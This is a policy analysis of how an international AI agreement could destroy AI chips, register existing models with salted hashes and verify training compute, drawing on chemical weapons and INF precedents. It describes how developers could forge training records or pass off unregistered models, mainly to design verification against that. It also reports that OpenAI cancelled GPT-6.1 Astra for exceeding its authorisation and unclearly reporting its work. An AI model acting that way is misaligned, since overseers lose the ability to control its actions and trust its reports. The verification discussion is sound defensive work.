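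Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state chose how to destroy its weapons, but it could not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Destruction had to be "essentially irreversible". Once a state declared its weapons, it could take them out of storage only to destroy them, and it could not replace the chemical or the shell during maintenance.

FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out in full the rights inspectors had at the destruction plants. They could stay as long as a plant was working. The state told them at least four hours before each shipment left storage, and they counted its contents on arrival. They could tag and sample individual shells, and watch the process until the empty shells were cut up.

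States had to act faster on factories. They had 90 days to close every plant that had made chemical weapons, which meant disconnecting the equipment, cutting the utilities and blocking road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors then sealed each plant and could return up to four times a year until the state destroyed it, which it had ten years to do. In "exceptional cases of compelling need", a state could ask to convert a plant to peaceful production instead. It then had to destroy all the specialised equipment, and the converted plant could be no easier to turn back to making weapons than any other chemical works. Inspectors kept free access for ten years after the conversion.

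The treaty has separate rules for weapons left over from earlier wars. States treat weapons made before 1925 as toxic waste. They must destroy decayed weapons made from 1925 to 1946, but the treaty's executive council can relax the deadlines. A state that abandoned weapons on another state's territory has to pay for their destruction and supply the experts and equipment, as Japan has done for shells its army left in China. States may leave in place any weapons they buried on their own land before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

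An AI agreement would need similar exceptions. Chips that owners threw away years ago are hardly worth digging up, so drafters could let a state declare an estimate of their number and leave them in the landfill. If a foreign company has left chips behind in a rented data centre, the rule on abandoned weapons would make the company's home state pay for destroying them.

### How states kept to it

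OPCW (2023) confirmed that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000 (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Both countries missed the 2007 and 2012 deadlines. Russia destroyed its first 1% in 2003, three years late, and finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last rocket at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The treaty did not allow an extension past 2012, so the other members let the two countries continue under closer reporting. No state left the treaty over the delay.

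The American programme to destroy chemical weapons started in 1990, seven years before the treaty took effect. By March 2004 it had destroyed just over 27% of the stock, according to *Chemical Weapons*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The treaty required 45% by the following month.

Costs rose much faster than output. In 1985 the Army expected to spend $1.7 billion on destroying its chemical weapons, and GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990) found that this estimate had doubled within five years. It reached $15 billion in 1998 and $24 billion in 2001, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003). Destroying the last tenth of the stock, at two sites in Colorado and Kentucky, would cost $12.1 billion (about $4 million a tonne), according to a 2017 estimate in the DOD Inspector General's *Chemical Demilitarization–Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Program* (2018).

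GAO blamed the delays on incidents at the plants, environmental permits, worries about emergency planning and funding shortfalls. Local people also fought the Army's plan to burn the chemicals. A citizens' leader in Kentucky told Rozei that the main challenge had been to make the military give up incineration, which it had chosen without asking the public, and neutralise the agent chemically instead. Most of these problems arose because the chemicals were poisonous, and shredding circuit boards wouldn't require an evacuation plan for the nearest town. Budget gaps could still delay chip destruction, and so could lawsuits by private owners, which the Army never faced.

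Destroying a declared stock also gives little assurance that no undeclared stock remains, as inspectors found in Syria. In March 2018, about five months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

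### Missiles in three years

The United States and the Soviet Union moved much faster under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty took effect in June 1988 and gave them three years to destroy the missiles. They met the deadline, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than 900 within the first 18 months. American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

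Two governments owned all the missiles, and inspectors could count them. Crews could burn the rocket motors and cut or crush what was left without first building an elaborate plant. Each side could also first remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance parts, which made the terms easier to accept. Chips are just as easy to count and much easier to crush, but their owners are mostly companies.

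The INF Treaty combined the destruction of missiles with round-the-clock monitoring at missile assembly plants, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. Those inspections ended in May 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Both countries had kept their rocket industries, so either could build banned missiles again.

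### Ten million chips on the same schedule

Suppose that states agreed to destroy 10 million H100-equivalents, half of what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, on the chemical weapons timetable. One way to judge each milestone is to ask how quickly a state that broke the agreement could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP on the chips that were left. If N chips remain and each runs at half its peak speed, the time in seconds is

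T = 10^26 ÷ (N × 5×10^14)

With all 10 million chips, T is 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours. Nobody could link millions of chips at scattered sites well enough to reach that time, so the largest single site is a better guide. The table uses an invented stock of 10 sites with 300,000 chips each, 30 sites with 100,000, 200 sites with 10,000, and 2 million chips at smaller sites. It assumes that states empty the largest sites first.

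| Year | Destroyed | Chips left | Run on all chips left | Largest site left | Run on that site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 million | 5.6 hours | 300,000 | 7.7 days |
| 3 | 1% | 9.9 million | 5.6 hours | 300,000 | 7.7 days |
| 5 | 20% | 8 million | 6.9 hours | 300,000 | 7.7 days |
| 7 | 45% | 5.5 million | 10.1 hours | 100,000 | 23 days |
| 10 | 100% | none | impossible | none | impossible |

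For the first five years, the schedule adds no time to a run at the largest site. Run time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so destroying half of them only doubles it. To stretch the run to a month on all remaining chips, states would have to destroy 99.2% of them. To stretch it to a year, they would have to destroy all but about 6,300.

The early steps would still show whether inspectors could do the work and whether the other side was really destroying chips. But a state could take part for seven years and then leave with most of its computing power intact. And as long as the factories kept running, chipmakers could replace all 10 million chips in about four months.

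### Should the largest sites go first?

The order in which states destroy sites matters more than the share of chips they destroy. If states in the example destroyed their smallest sites first, they could reach the 45% milestone in year 7 with every 300,000-chip site intact. If they first emptied every site of 100,000 or more chips, they would have destroyed 60% of the stock, and a 10^26 run at the largest remaining site would take 231 days. A chip schedule should therefore set a falling limit on the size of any single site, with the share destroyed as a secondary target.

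Large sites are also the easiest to check after destruction, because their power demand disappears from the grid. In the example, 40 sites hold the first 6 million chips, few enough for inspectors to live at each one.

The largest sites hold the newest and most efficient chips and probably serve the most people. Nearly all the known ones are American. If chips at the largest sites were destroyed first, American companies would do most of the early destruction, while China, with no known site of comparable size, would give up little. If both countries destroyed the same percentage of their chips at each step, the burden would be proportional, but the United States would keep its seven-to-one lead until the final step. The US government would probably want something in return for going first, such as a halt to Huawei's chip production.

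Emptying the large sites would also do little to enforce a training limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips could finish a run of that size in 2.3 days, and one with 1,000 chips in 23 days. To prevent such runs, states would have to destroy or closely monitor the small clusters too, which are the hardest to find.

### Ways to put a chip out of use

States could disable chips in several ways, some much easier to undo than others. The times in the table are rough estimates for a state that has prepared to restart.

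| Method | Time to undo | How an inspector could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the site and seal it | Hours to days | Seals, power meters, infrared images |
| Remove the network switches and cables | Weeks to months | Counting the parts and holding them elsewhere |
| Remove transformers and cooling plant | Months, or two years or more if new transformers are needed | Satellite images and visits |
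| Burn out the chip electrically | Permanent, if it worked | Testing each chip, since damage may not show |
| Crush or punch through the processor and memory | Permanent | Looking at each chip |
| Shred the boards and melt the pieces | Permanent | Watching, weighing and sampling |

Iran's nuclear programme shows how much the choice between destroying and disabling equipment matters, because sealed storage lasted only as long as the 2015 nuclear deal did. Under the deal, Iran removed about 13,000 of its roughly 19,000 uranium centrifuges and stored them under IAEA monitoring. It also removed the core of a reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete. American officials estimated that the deal as a whole increased the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran rebuilt its enrichment capacity,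 and within a few years the estimate had fallen to weeks.

A press or drill can ruin an H100's processor, a piece of silicon of about eight square centimetres, in a second. The operator must also destroy the memory stacks mounted on the same base, because intact stacks are valuable to anyone assembling new chips. An ordinary electronic-waste shredder can leave pieces several centimetres wide, so inspectors would want a finer setting.

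Shredding capacity would not be a problem. An H100 plug-in card weighs a little over a kilogram, so 10 million of them would weigh about 12,000 tonnes, compared with the roughly 62 million tonnes of electronics thrown away worldwide in 2022. If one team of inspectors could check 2,000 chips a day and watch their destruction, 100 teams would need 50 days for all 10 million. Transport and lawsuits would take longer than the shredding, but the INF Treaty's three-year deadline would still be a better model than the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-year deadline.

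### Proving that the right chips died

An inspector beside a shredder can easily see that a chip has been destroyed, but will find it harder to confirm that it was a working chip from the register. A state could shred broken cards or counterfeits with copied serial numbers and keep the working chips.

Inspectors could adapt the tags and seals that the chemical weapons inspectors used. At the data centre they would read the identifier inside each running chip, compare it with the register and seal the chips in crates. At the shredder they would check the seals and run a short speed test on a random sample of chips before destruction. If a state had swapped 10,000 of the 10 million chips (0.1%), testing 3,000 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. The tests would take little effort compared with the rest of the work, but they would need enough servers on site.

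Under Article V of the MIRI draft, parties may not destroy AI chips without oversight, because unsupervised destruction would leave the same gap in the records as secret removal. The agreement's technical body has to approve the method and receives a destruction certificate for each case. Scher and colleagues leave the details to an annex they have not written. A useful certificate would need to include at least the chip's identifier, the place, date and method of destruction, and the signatures of inspectors from more than one country.

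The draft's ban on salvage without permission also covers the resale of parts. The main reason to be strict is memory, since a state with hidden processors could complete them with salvaged memory stacks. But the ban, read literally, could also cover heat sinks and the gold in circuit boards. The technical body could grant standing permission to recycle metal once a chip has been shredded, which would recover some of the cost without returning working parts to the market.

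### The case for destroying them

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons an agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. The agreement protects its members only if breakout time is longer than the time they need to notice, confirm the facts, agree on a response and carry it out. Governments have often taken months over the last two steps.

If a site of 300,000 chips stays in place under inspection, a state that expels the inspectors could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days and one of 10^27 FLOP in 77 days. If the state had to bring the chips out of storage and rebuild the network first, it would need weeks or months more. If all chips were gone but the factories still worked, new processors would take about three months to produce, plus some weeks for packaging and testing. After that, output at the 2026 pace would fill the site in four days. The total would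 probably be about half a year. Breakout would approach the decade or more that Scher and colleagues estimate only if the factories were gone too.

How much time is enough depends on how much computing a dangerous system would take, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's best models to superintelligence. If a dangerous system took ten times the computing of the largest known training run, or 5×10^27 FLOP, the 300,000-chip site would need more than a year to train it, and other governments would have time to act even with every chip still in place. If better algorithms made 10^26 FLOP enough, those governments would have about a week.

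Destruction would also make monitoring much simpler. If all large clusters were banned, inspectors would not need to check what a cluster was computing. They could do without network taps and re-running declared work, and look only for buildings whose power demand suggests a large cluster.

Undeclared chips weaken both arguments. Destroying 10 million declared chips does nothing to a hidden 20,000, which could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. It also makes the hidden chips more valuable, because if everyone else had destroyed theirs, the owner of those 20,000 might have the largest AI cluster on Earth, and rivals would have no computing power to catch up with. Whether destruction makes the world safer therefore depends on how sure inspectors can be that a declaration was complete, and they couldn't be very sure with a million or more H100-equivalents in doubt in China alone.

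Factories are the other weak point, and the chemical weapons rules would not help much. Those rules required that a converted weapons plant be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any other plant. A leading chip factory that switched from AI processors to phone processors would pass that test, but it would use largely the same machines and could switch back within one production cycle, a matter of months. Controls would work better on more specialised steps, such as making high-bandwidth memory and joining it to the processor.

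### What owners and users would lose

Destroying AI chips, unlike destroying chemical weapons, would take away useful services. The chips run translation, software tools, medical research and much of the internet's search and advertising. At 2025 prices, 10 million H100-equivalents would cost about $310 billion. If owners could rent them all out at $2 an hour, they would earn about $175 billion a year before paying for electricity and staff.

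The loss would extend well beyond the chips. The buildings and power lines designed for them could serve ordinary computers, but few customers would need that much power in one place. Some cloud companies have borrowed billions of dollars with their chips as security, so lenders would lose money too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state pays for destroying its own weapons and for the inspections. Under the same rule, the United States would pay about 72% of the bill if the 10 million chips came from each country in proportion to its share.

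Whether the US government would have to compensate chip owners might depend on how it had the chips destroyed. In Mugler v. Kansas (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas close breweries without compensation because the state was forbidding a harmful use of the property rather than taking it. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the court required the government to pay for taking part of a farmer's raisin crop. A 2018 rule required owners of bump stocks (devices that let a rifle fire faster) to destroy them or hand them in, and courts rejected claims for payment, partly because federal law had long restricted machine guns.

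Chips fall between these cases. An order for owners to destroy their chips looks more like the brewery ban, while it would be closer to the raisin case if the government collected the chips and shredded them. But no U.S. law restricted owning AI chips when companies bought them, so the companies could argue that they had no warning. If Congress wanted a quick start, it would do better to promise payment than to wait for the courts.

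The cost of destroying chips depends on when it happens. If companies depreciate chips evenly over five years and the average chip is a year old, 10 million chips have a book value of about $250 billion. If owners first used them under monitoring for three more years, the book value would fall to about $60 billion. Waiting would make destruction much cheaper, but breakout times would be short during those three years.

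### Why the MIRI draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because they trust monitoring and enforcement and want people to keep the safe uses of existing models. They describe this as a balance between political viability and effectiveness, and acknowledge that it may not be the best one. They also think consolidating the chips can partly substitute for destroying them, because parties would know where the chips are and could disable them later if a state kept violating the agreement. They argue that data centres can probably be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

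This reasoning is convincing for most countries but much weaker for the United States and China, since neither could easily disable the other's data centres without risking a war between nuclear powers. Destroying the chips means that nobody has to act in a crisis. A president would have good reason to prefer it if he doubted that his successors would bomb or sabotage a Chinese data centre within weeks, or that China would refrain from doing the same to one in Indiana.

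In the best-known call for a shutdown, a March 2023 essay in Time magazine, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "Shut down all the large GPU clusters," and asked for no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, but he did not ask them to destroy the chips in the clusters they shut down. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, proposes gathering the chips in places where several countries can monitor them, which is close to the MIRI draft.

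The draft could come close to his 2023 demand in its first years, because chips that inspectors can't monitor well enough have to stay off. States could manage that period with rules like those for chemical weapons factories. They could close the largest sites within 90 days, removing the links and disconnecting the power equipment, and set a date by which the chips either return to monitored use or are shredded. In the example, the owners of the 40 largest sites would lose up to $105 billion a year in rent, so governments would be under heavy pressure to reopen the sites before the monitoring worked. Governments would find it harder to give in if the treaty set the date and made destruction the default.

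## Registering existing models and proving their age

Chips have serial numbers, invoices and a date of manufacture, but nothing in a model's weights file shows when its developer trained it. The file's timestamp doesn't prove the model's age, because anyone can change the timestamp.

An agreement that treats old models better than new ones, as the MIRI draft does, gives developers a reason to lie about a model's age. A developer that broke the draft's training ban could make its new model look legal by claiming to have finished it years ago and kept it for internal use. Outsiders would find that claim hard to disprove.

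The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have states register chips and hand over checkpoints of monitored new training runs on request, but its articles on training and chips don't create a register of existing models. If inspectors found an unfamiliar model with a trillion weights on a company's servers in the agreement's third year, they would have no list to compare it with. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so the company would have a strong reason to claim that the model predated the agreement.

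### What belongs on the register

A model register should record which weights existed on the cut-off date. Other rules should govern the right to use them. The register needs to cover only models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, because a developer could get approval to train a smaller one anyway. The mid-2025 count was 50 to 100 models. Adding newer and unreleased ones might raise it to a few hundred, which is still far fewer than the number of chip clusters.

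| Holding | Who registers it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Released model with private weights | The developer, for each version on offer | Outsiders can't date the file |
| Open-weight model | The agreement's technical body | Dated public copies already prove its age, and users can't be expected to file |
| Finished but unreleased model | The developer | Otherwise developers would release it early to protect it |
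| Intermediate checkpoints | The developer, for the latest one in each run and any it wants to build on | Each one is a usable model |
| Fine-tuned versions | The developer, if the extra training was large | Small variants are too numerous and can share their parent's entry |

Unreleased models are the hardest to settle, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company planned to launch in October 2026, is a good test case. Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing The New York Times, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model fell short of its safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had not met the standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users clearly what work it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After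 Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new launch date. However, Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, meaning the weights before post-training.

Suppose an agreement's cut-off date had been 1 October 2026. If only released models kept their status as existing models, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to sell GPT-6.1 Astra to a few customers in September, even though the model had failed the company's own tests. If registration gave a right to release, the agreement would protect a model that its maker considered unfit for the public. A register that only establishes a model's age avoids both problems. OpenAI would also have to register the base model separately from the finished version.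 Otherwise, its later models would be built from a base model with no proven date.

A rival government could object that unreleased models are the easiest to make up. Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI employees and journalists talked about it, but a military laboratory would say nothing about its models. Registering a model by the deadline answers this objection, and the developer can do so without revealing the model.

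### Depositing a hash by the deadline

The method relies on a cryptographic hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short code, often 256 bits long. The same file always produces the same code. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that matches a given code. A secret registration would have five steps:

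1. The developer saves the weights in an agreed standard format and generates a long random number, called a salt.
2. It computes the hash of the salt and the file together. At a gigabyte per second, this takes about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte file.
3. It sends the hash to the register by the deadline and keeps the file and the salt.
4. The register publishes every hash it has received, so that nobody, including its own staff, can slip one in later under an earlier date.
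5. If inspectors later question the model's age, the developer brings the file and the salt to a secure room, where they recompute the hash. If it matches, the file existed by the deadline.

The salt stops someone who has a copy of the weights, such as a thief, from hashing them and finding the matching entry on the register. It also protects short entries such as a training-compute figure, which an outsider could otherwise work out by hashing every plausible value. A developer that loses the salt can no longer prove what its entry contains, so it should store copies in several places.

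From 1995, the American company Surety printed a weekly hash in The New York Times' classified pages to prove the dates of its customers' documents. The United States and China could exchange their lists of model hashes on the cut-off date, which would stop either government from backdating its own companies' models.

A state need not reveal how many models it has. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a declaration of this kind for North Korea's nuclear sites. The state hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single code remains. It could hand over that code on a sheet of paper and reveal one site at a time, without giving away a list of targets. A country with 1,000 models would also deposit one code. To reveal a single model, it would supply that model's entry and ten other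 codes totaling 320 bytes, and the other 999 entries would stay hidden.

The two governments may distrust each other's hash functions. Philippe and colleagues point out that several functions can be combined so that the result stays secure as long as at least one of them is secure. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a warhead-tracking system that combines American and Russian standards in this way. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. An AI register could combine the American SHA-3 with SM3, the Chinese standard.

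States should have to submit hashes of their existing models by the cut-off date, though descriptions of each model could follow later. If states had 120 days to register models, as the MIRI draft gives them for chips, a site with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP before the deadline, as large as the biggest known run.

A matching hash proves that the file existed by the deadline and that the depositor had it. It doesn't prove that the depositor trained the model, since someone could register a stolen copy. It also shows nothing about how the model was trained, who else has a copy, or whether the list is complete. In the North Korean scheme, the United States could name a suspicious location and ask whether the declaration covered it. The design has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map grid, so North Korea could prove either that its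 declaration listed a location or that it didn't. A model register doesn't need proofs of absence, because the holder of a suspect model has to open an entry that matches it. If the holder can't, the model counts as unregistered.

### Cheating with a registered file

Depositing thousands of random codes would gain a developer nothing, because it can't know in advance what weights a future run will produce. Depositing many half-trained checkpoints is more useful, because each one really is old and the developer could claim a separate allowance of later training for it. Under the MIRI draft that allowance is 10^23 FLOP, so 100 checkpoints from one run would give 10^25, ten times the draft's ceiling for a new model. The developer could train several copies on different data and average their weights, which sometimes works nearly as well as one longer run. The remedy is to give each family of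 models a single allowance, shared by every checkpoint and descendant. The developer would then have to state which run each entry came from and choose within a few months which checkpoint to build on.

**Changing the file format** means a model's file no longer matches the registered one, even when the model stays the same. Companies routinely round weights to fewer bits, split them across servers or rename parts of the file. They can also reorder the units inside a layer without changing what the model does. A developer could therefore present an unregistered model and blame the mismatch on conversion. To prevent this, the developer should have to produce the registered original and the conversion program, so that inspectors can run the program in a secure room and compare the result with the file in use.

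Inspectors also need to know that the servers run that file. They could re-run a sample of the servers' answers, as they would for other declared work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that, with exact comparisons, checking 3,200 answers of 6,000 tokens (word fragments) each from a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would take about 3.8×10^18 operations. About three server processors could do that in a day.

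**Training added after registration** is the most serious of these attacks, since some later training will probably be legal. A developer could spend 10^25 FLOP improving a registered model and declare only 10^23. Perry's warhead system suggests a way to track this training. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of sealed entries with every entry tied to the one before, so that a state can't rewrite the history. Before using each new version of a model, the developer would deposit an entry with the new hash, the parent's entry and the declared amount of training.

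Inspectors could then re-run parts of the declared training. In a trial described in *ReplayAudit* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights for 100 steps, planting two false reports and one skipped update. A checker that picked stretches at random rejected the record after replaying 34 steps. It took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. This was one short run, and for large ones checking would have to take well under 40% of the training time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tests a similar approach for private models and finds that hashing the record less often slows training less, but inspectors then have to recompute longer stretches, and small rounding differences between machines build up.

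Replaying the declared training steps shows that they happened, but it would not reveal an undeclared stage unless that stage left a gap in the record. So inspectors would still need to know what else the developer's chips were doing.

### Checking how much computing a model took

Inspectors may need to know how much computing went into a model, for instance to decide whether its developer had to register it. The operator's records are the easiest evidence to get. Inspectors can check them against how much computing the chips could have done, as they would when monitoring old chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, declared and actual totals can differ even when the operator is honest, because chips repeat some calculations during training to save memory.

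Such records are also easy to falsify. In an example from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a developer claims that 80% of a data centre runs finished models and 20% trains new ones, when the whole site is training one model. If the site had 100,000 H100s running at half speed, the developer would hide about 10^26 FLOP of training in a month. A developer could also describe one large run as several small, unrelated ones.

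Stronger evidence comes from the training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines as the settings, the data and the weights saved along the way. Re-running all of the training would take as much computation as the original run. In a method called proof of learning, inspectors instead re-run a few stretches between saved checkpoints and check whether they get nearly the same weights. If a tenth of the stretches were false, checking 30 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

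According to *SciCheck* (2026), researchers soon found ways to forge these records with less computation than honest training takes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the main ones and tests defences. A forger can start from weights that are already close to the finished model and call them random. They can join the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides whatever the second run did earlier, or invent checkpoints by blending two real ones. They can also train on extra data and leave it out of the record.

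Choi and colleagues trained a small language model with 124 million weights and saved it every 1,000 steps. They found that a model fits the text it has just trained on slightly better than other text, and that this advantage fades as training goes on. Checkpoints made by blending others lacked this pattern. A training record spliced together from separate runs showed an abrupt jump in the weights, and the later model showed no trace of the earlier data. With 1% of the data sampled, the tests took about 1.3% as much computing as the training. They did not detect undeclared data, but re-running the affected stretch of training did. Modest additions of undeclared data in a few stretches would escape detection.

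That last weakness matters less for a compute limit than for finding hidden behaviour, because adding 1% more data adds only about 1% more computing. To hide most of a run, a developer would have to forge a large part of the record. The bigger problem for existing models is that developers must set up the defence against false starting points before training begins. Choi and colleagues derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data itself, so that a forger can't choose them to suit the forgery. Hardly any developers of existing models would have done this. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the data doesn't exist in advance.

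Later work has made forgery harder. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) models a wide range of forgeries and reports that its scheme resists attacks that broke earlier ones. *PoLO* (2025) hides in each checkpoint a mark that depends on the previous checkpoint. It does not re-run training, so attacks on re-running do not apply, but the marks show the order of checkpoints rather than the amount of computing. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks steps during training.

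Two systems from September 2026 go further. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same bits. Ordinary training runs can't be repeated this way, because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. The OPEN-1B software fixes the order, with some loss of speed, and many volunteers can share the checking. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that adds a signed record to each update and re-runs randomly chosen updates. On a model of about two billion weights, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program on its own machines, which is a strong assumption when the developer is a government.

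Proofs that don't require trusting the developer are much further from being practical. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each training update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving one update of a trillion-weight model would take about a day, and training takes many thousands of updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that such proofs don't keep the model's design secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that would issue receipts for the amount of computing used to produce each set of weights, but these would help only with models trained on future chips.

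None of these systems can be added to a training run that has already finished, and the tests so far involve models hundreds of times smaller than the largest. For existing models, inspectors would have to work with whatever records developers kept. A full training checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights can take up about 12 terabytes, so many developers probably delete most of their checkpoints. An agreement could forbid such deletions from the day it is signed.

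Developers could also deposit a hash of their logs, data lists and remaining checkpoints along with the model's hash. They could still have forged the records before depositing the hash, but they could not change them later to fit an inspector's questions. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how to seal a training record so that a developer can reveal parts of it on request. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype that produces signed records automatically, though so far only for simple models that classify images or tables.

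Even partial checks of the largest models would take a lot of compute. Re-running 1% of a 5×10^26 FLOP training run takes 5×10^24 FLOP, which is five times the MIRI draft's ceiling and would occupy 10,000 H100s at half speed for about 12 days. Drafters would have to exempt audits from the ceiling. This should be fairly safe, since an honest replay only reproduces weights the developer already has.

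Few proposals combine these tools. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work. Of these two tools, the MIRI draft includes only re-running.

### Finding models that nobody registered

Data centres are the best place to look for unregistered models. Once inspectors monitor declared chips, they can require every large model on them to match a registered file or an approved new run. If the network device from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* were installed at the edge of the site, it would record an unexplained transfer when an undeclared model arrived. Small private clusters would escape this check. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets people keep undeclared have enough memory for a model with a trillion weights. Their owner could use an unregistered model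 but could not serve many customers with it.

Old computing records can also reveal a model missing from the register. If a company's chips did 10^26 FLOP of training in the year before the cut-off date and its registered models account for half of that, inspectors can ask about the rest. Failed experiments will explain some of the gap. Former employees, benchmark results and product announcements can also reveal unregistered models. GPT-6.1 Astra became public through its developer's own staff.

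Inspectors can sometimes tell that a model is too new by asking it questions. If it can describe events after the cut-off date without access to a search tool, it has had some training since then. That training might have been a small, permitted update, so inspectors would have to ask for the update's entry in the register. A model's failure to describe recent events doesn't prove that it is old, because a developer can remove recent material from the training data.

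### Losing the status of an existing model

The simplest rule is that an unregistered model counts as new. If it was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, it would then be illegal to use, whatever its real age. This gives developers a reason to register every model they might want to use later, and inspectors don't have to prove when someone trained a model. The rule wouldn't delete existing copies of an unregistered model, but a company could no longer sell access to it or run it in a monitored data centre.

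Without exceptions, the rule would punish some honest holders. A company might overlook a model it acquired in a merger, and a user of an open-weight model has no control over whether its developer files on time. The technical body could register public models itself before the deadline, using copies from the main download sites. It could accept late entries for private models for six months if independent evidence, such as a backup held by another firm or logs that inspectors had already sealed, showed that the model was trained before the cut-off date. The developer's word or unsealed records would not be enough, since a developer that trained a model after that date could produce both.

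Drafters should also treat a failure to register a model differently from a forbidden training run. Under the MIRI draft's presumption, a company that forgot to register an old model could face the same accusation as one that was secretly building superintelligence. For the first company, losing the right to use the model seems penalty enough. Drafters could reserve sanctions and the draft's harsher measures for cases with evidence of training after the cut-off date, such as a model containing information about later events that no declared update explains.

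## Setting limits on the use and further training of existing models

An agreement also needs rules for what people may do with a model once its developer has proved its age. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep running a model that predates the agreement's entry into force, however much computing power was used to train it. Developers may also train it further, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, a tenth of the draft's ceiling for new models.

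### The MIRI draft's cap on further training

Scher and colleagues propose capping further training of existing models because they see no way to stop people from using them. In mid-2025 they counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many had published the weights. A ban on substantially changing these models could still work, because that takes many chips, and inspectors can watch large groups of chips.

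The team also did not believe the leading models of the time were yet dangerous in the sense relevant to the agreement, as it explained in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

Post-training here includes adding recent facts, adapting the model for a customer and running months of reinforcement learning. Prompting doesn't count, because it doesn't change the weights.

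Scher and colleagues call the draft's numbers best guesses and give no calculation for the limit of 10^23 operations, but what it allows can be estimated. Training on one token takes about six operations for each weight the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time could therefore train on about 170 billion tokens, or the text of more than a million books, which is plenty for repairs and customisation. On H100s running at half their peak speed, this would take about 55,000 chip-hours and cost about $110,000 at $2 an hour.

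For training that uses between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, the developer must give the technical body its training code and supervised access to its data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. These requirements could delay urgent repairs. If users found a way to get weapons instructions out of an American model, the company might need a Chinese inspector's signature to retrain it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, the version on the book's website, treats training as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period. Both versions allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, and drafters could add safety repairs to that list.

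The cap also restricts small old models more than new ones. A developer could train a new model from scratch with up to 10^24 FLOP, but could add only 10^23 to a 2024 model trained with 10^22. Drafters could fix this by allowing further training of small old models until their total training compute reaches 10^24 FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which only two would regulate post-training. The MIRI draft sets a numerical limit, while Miotti's proposal does not.

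### The EU's rules for older models

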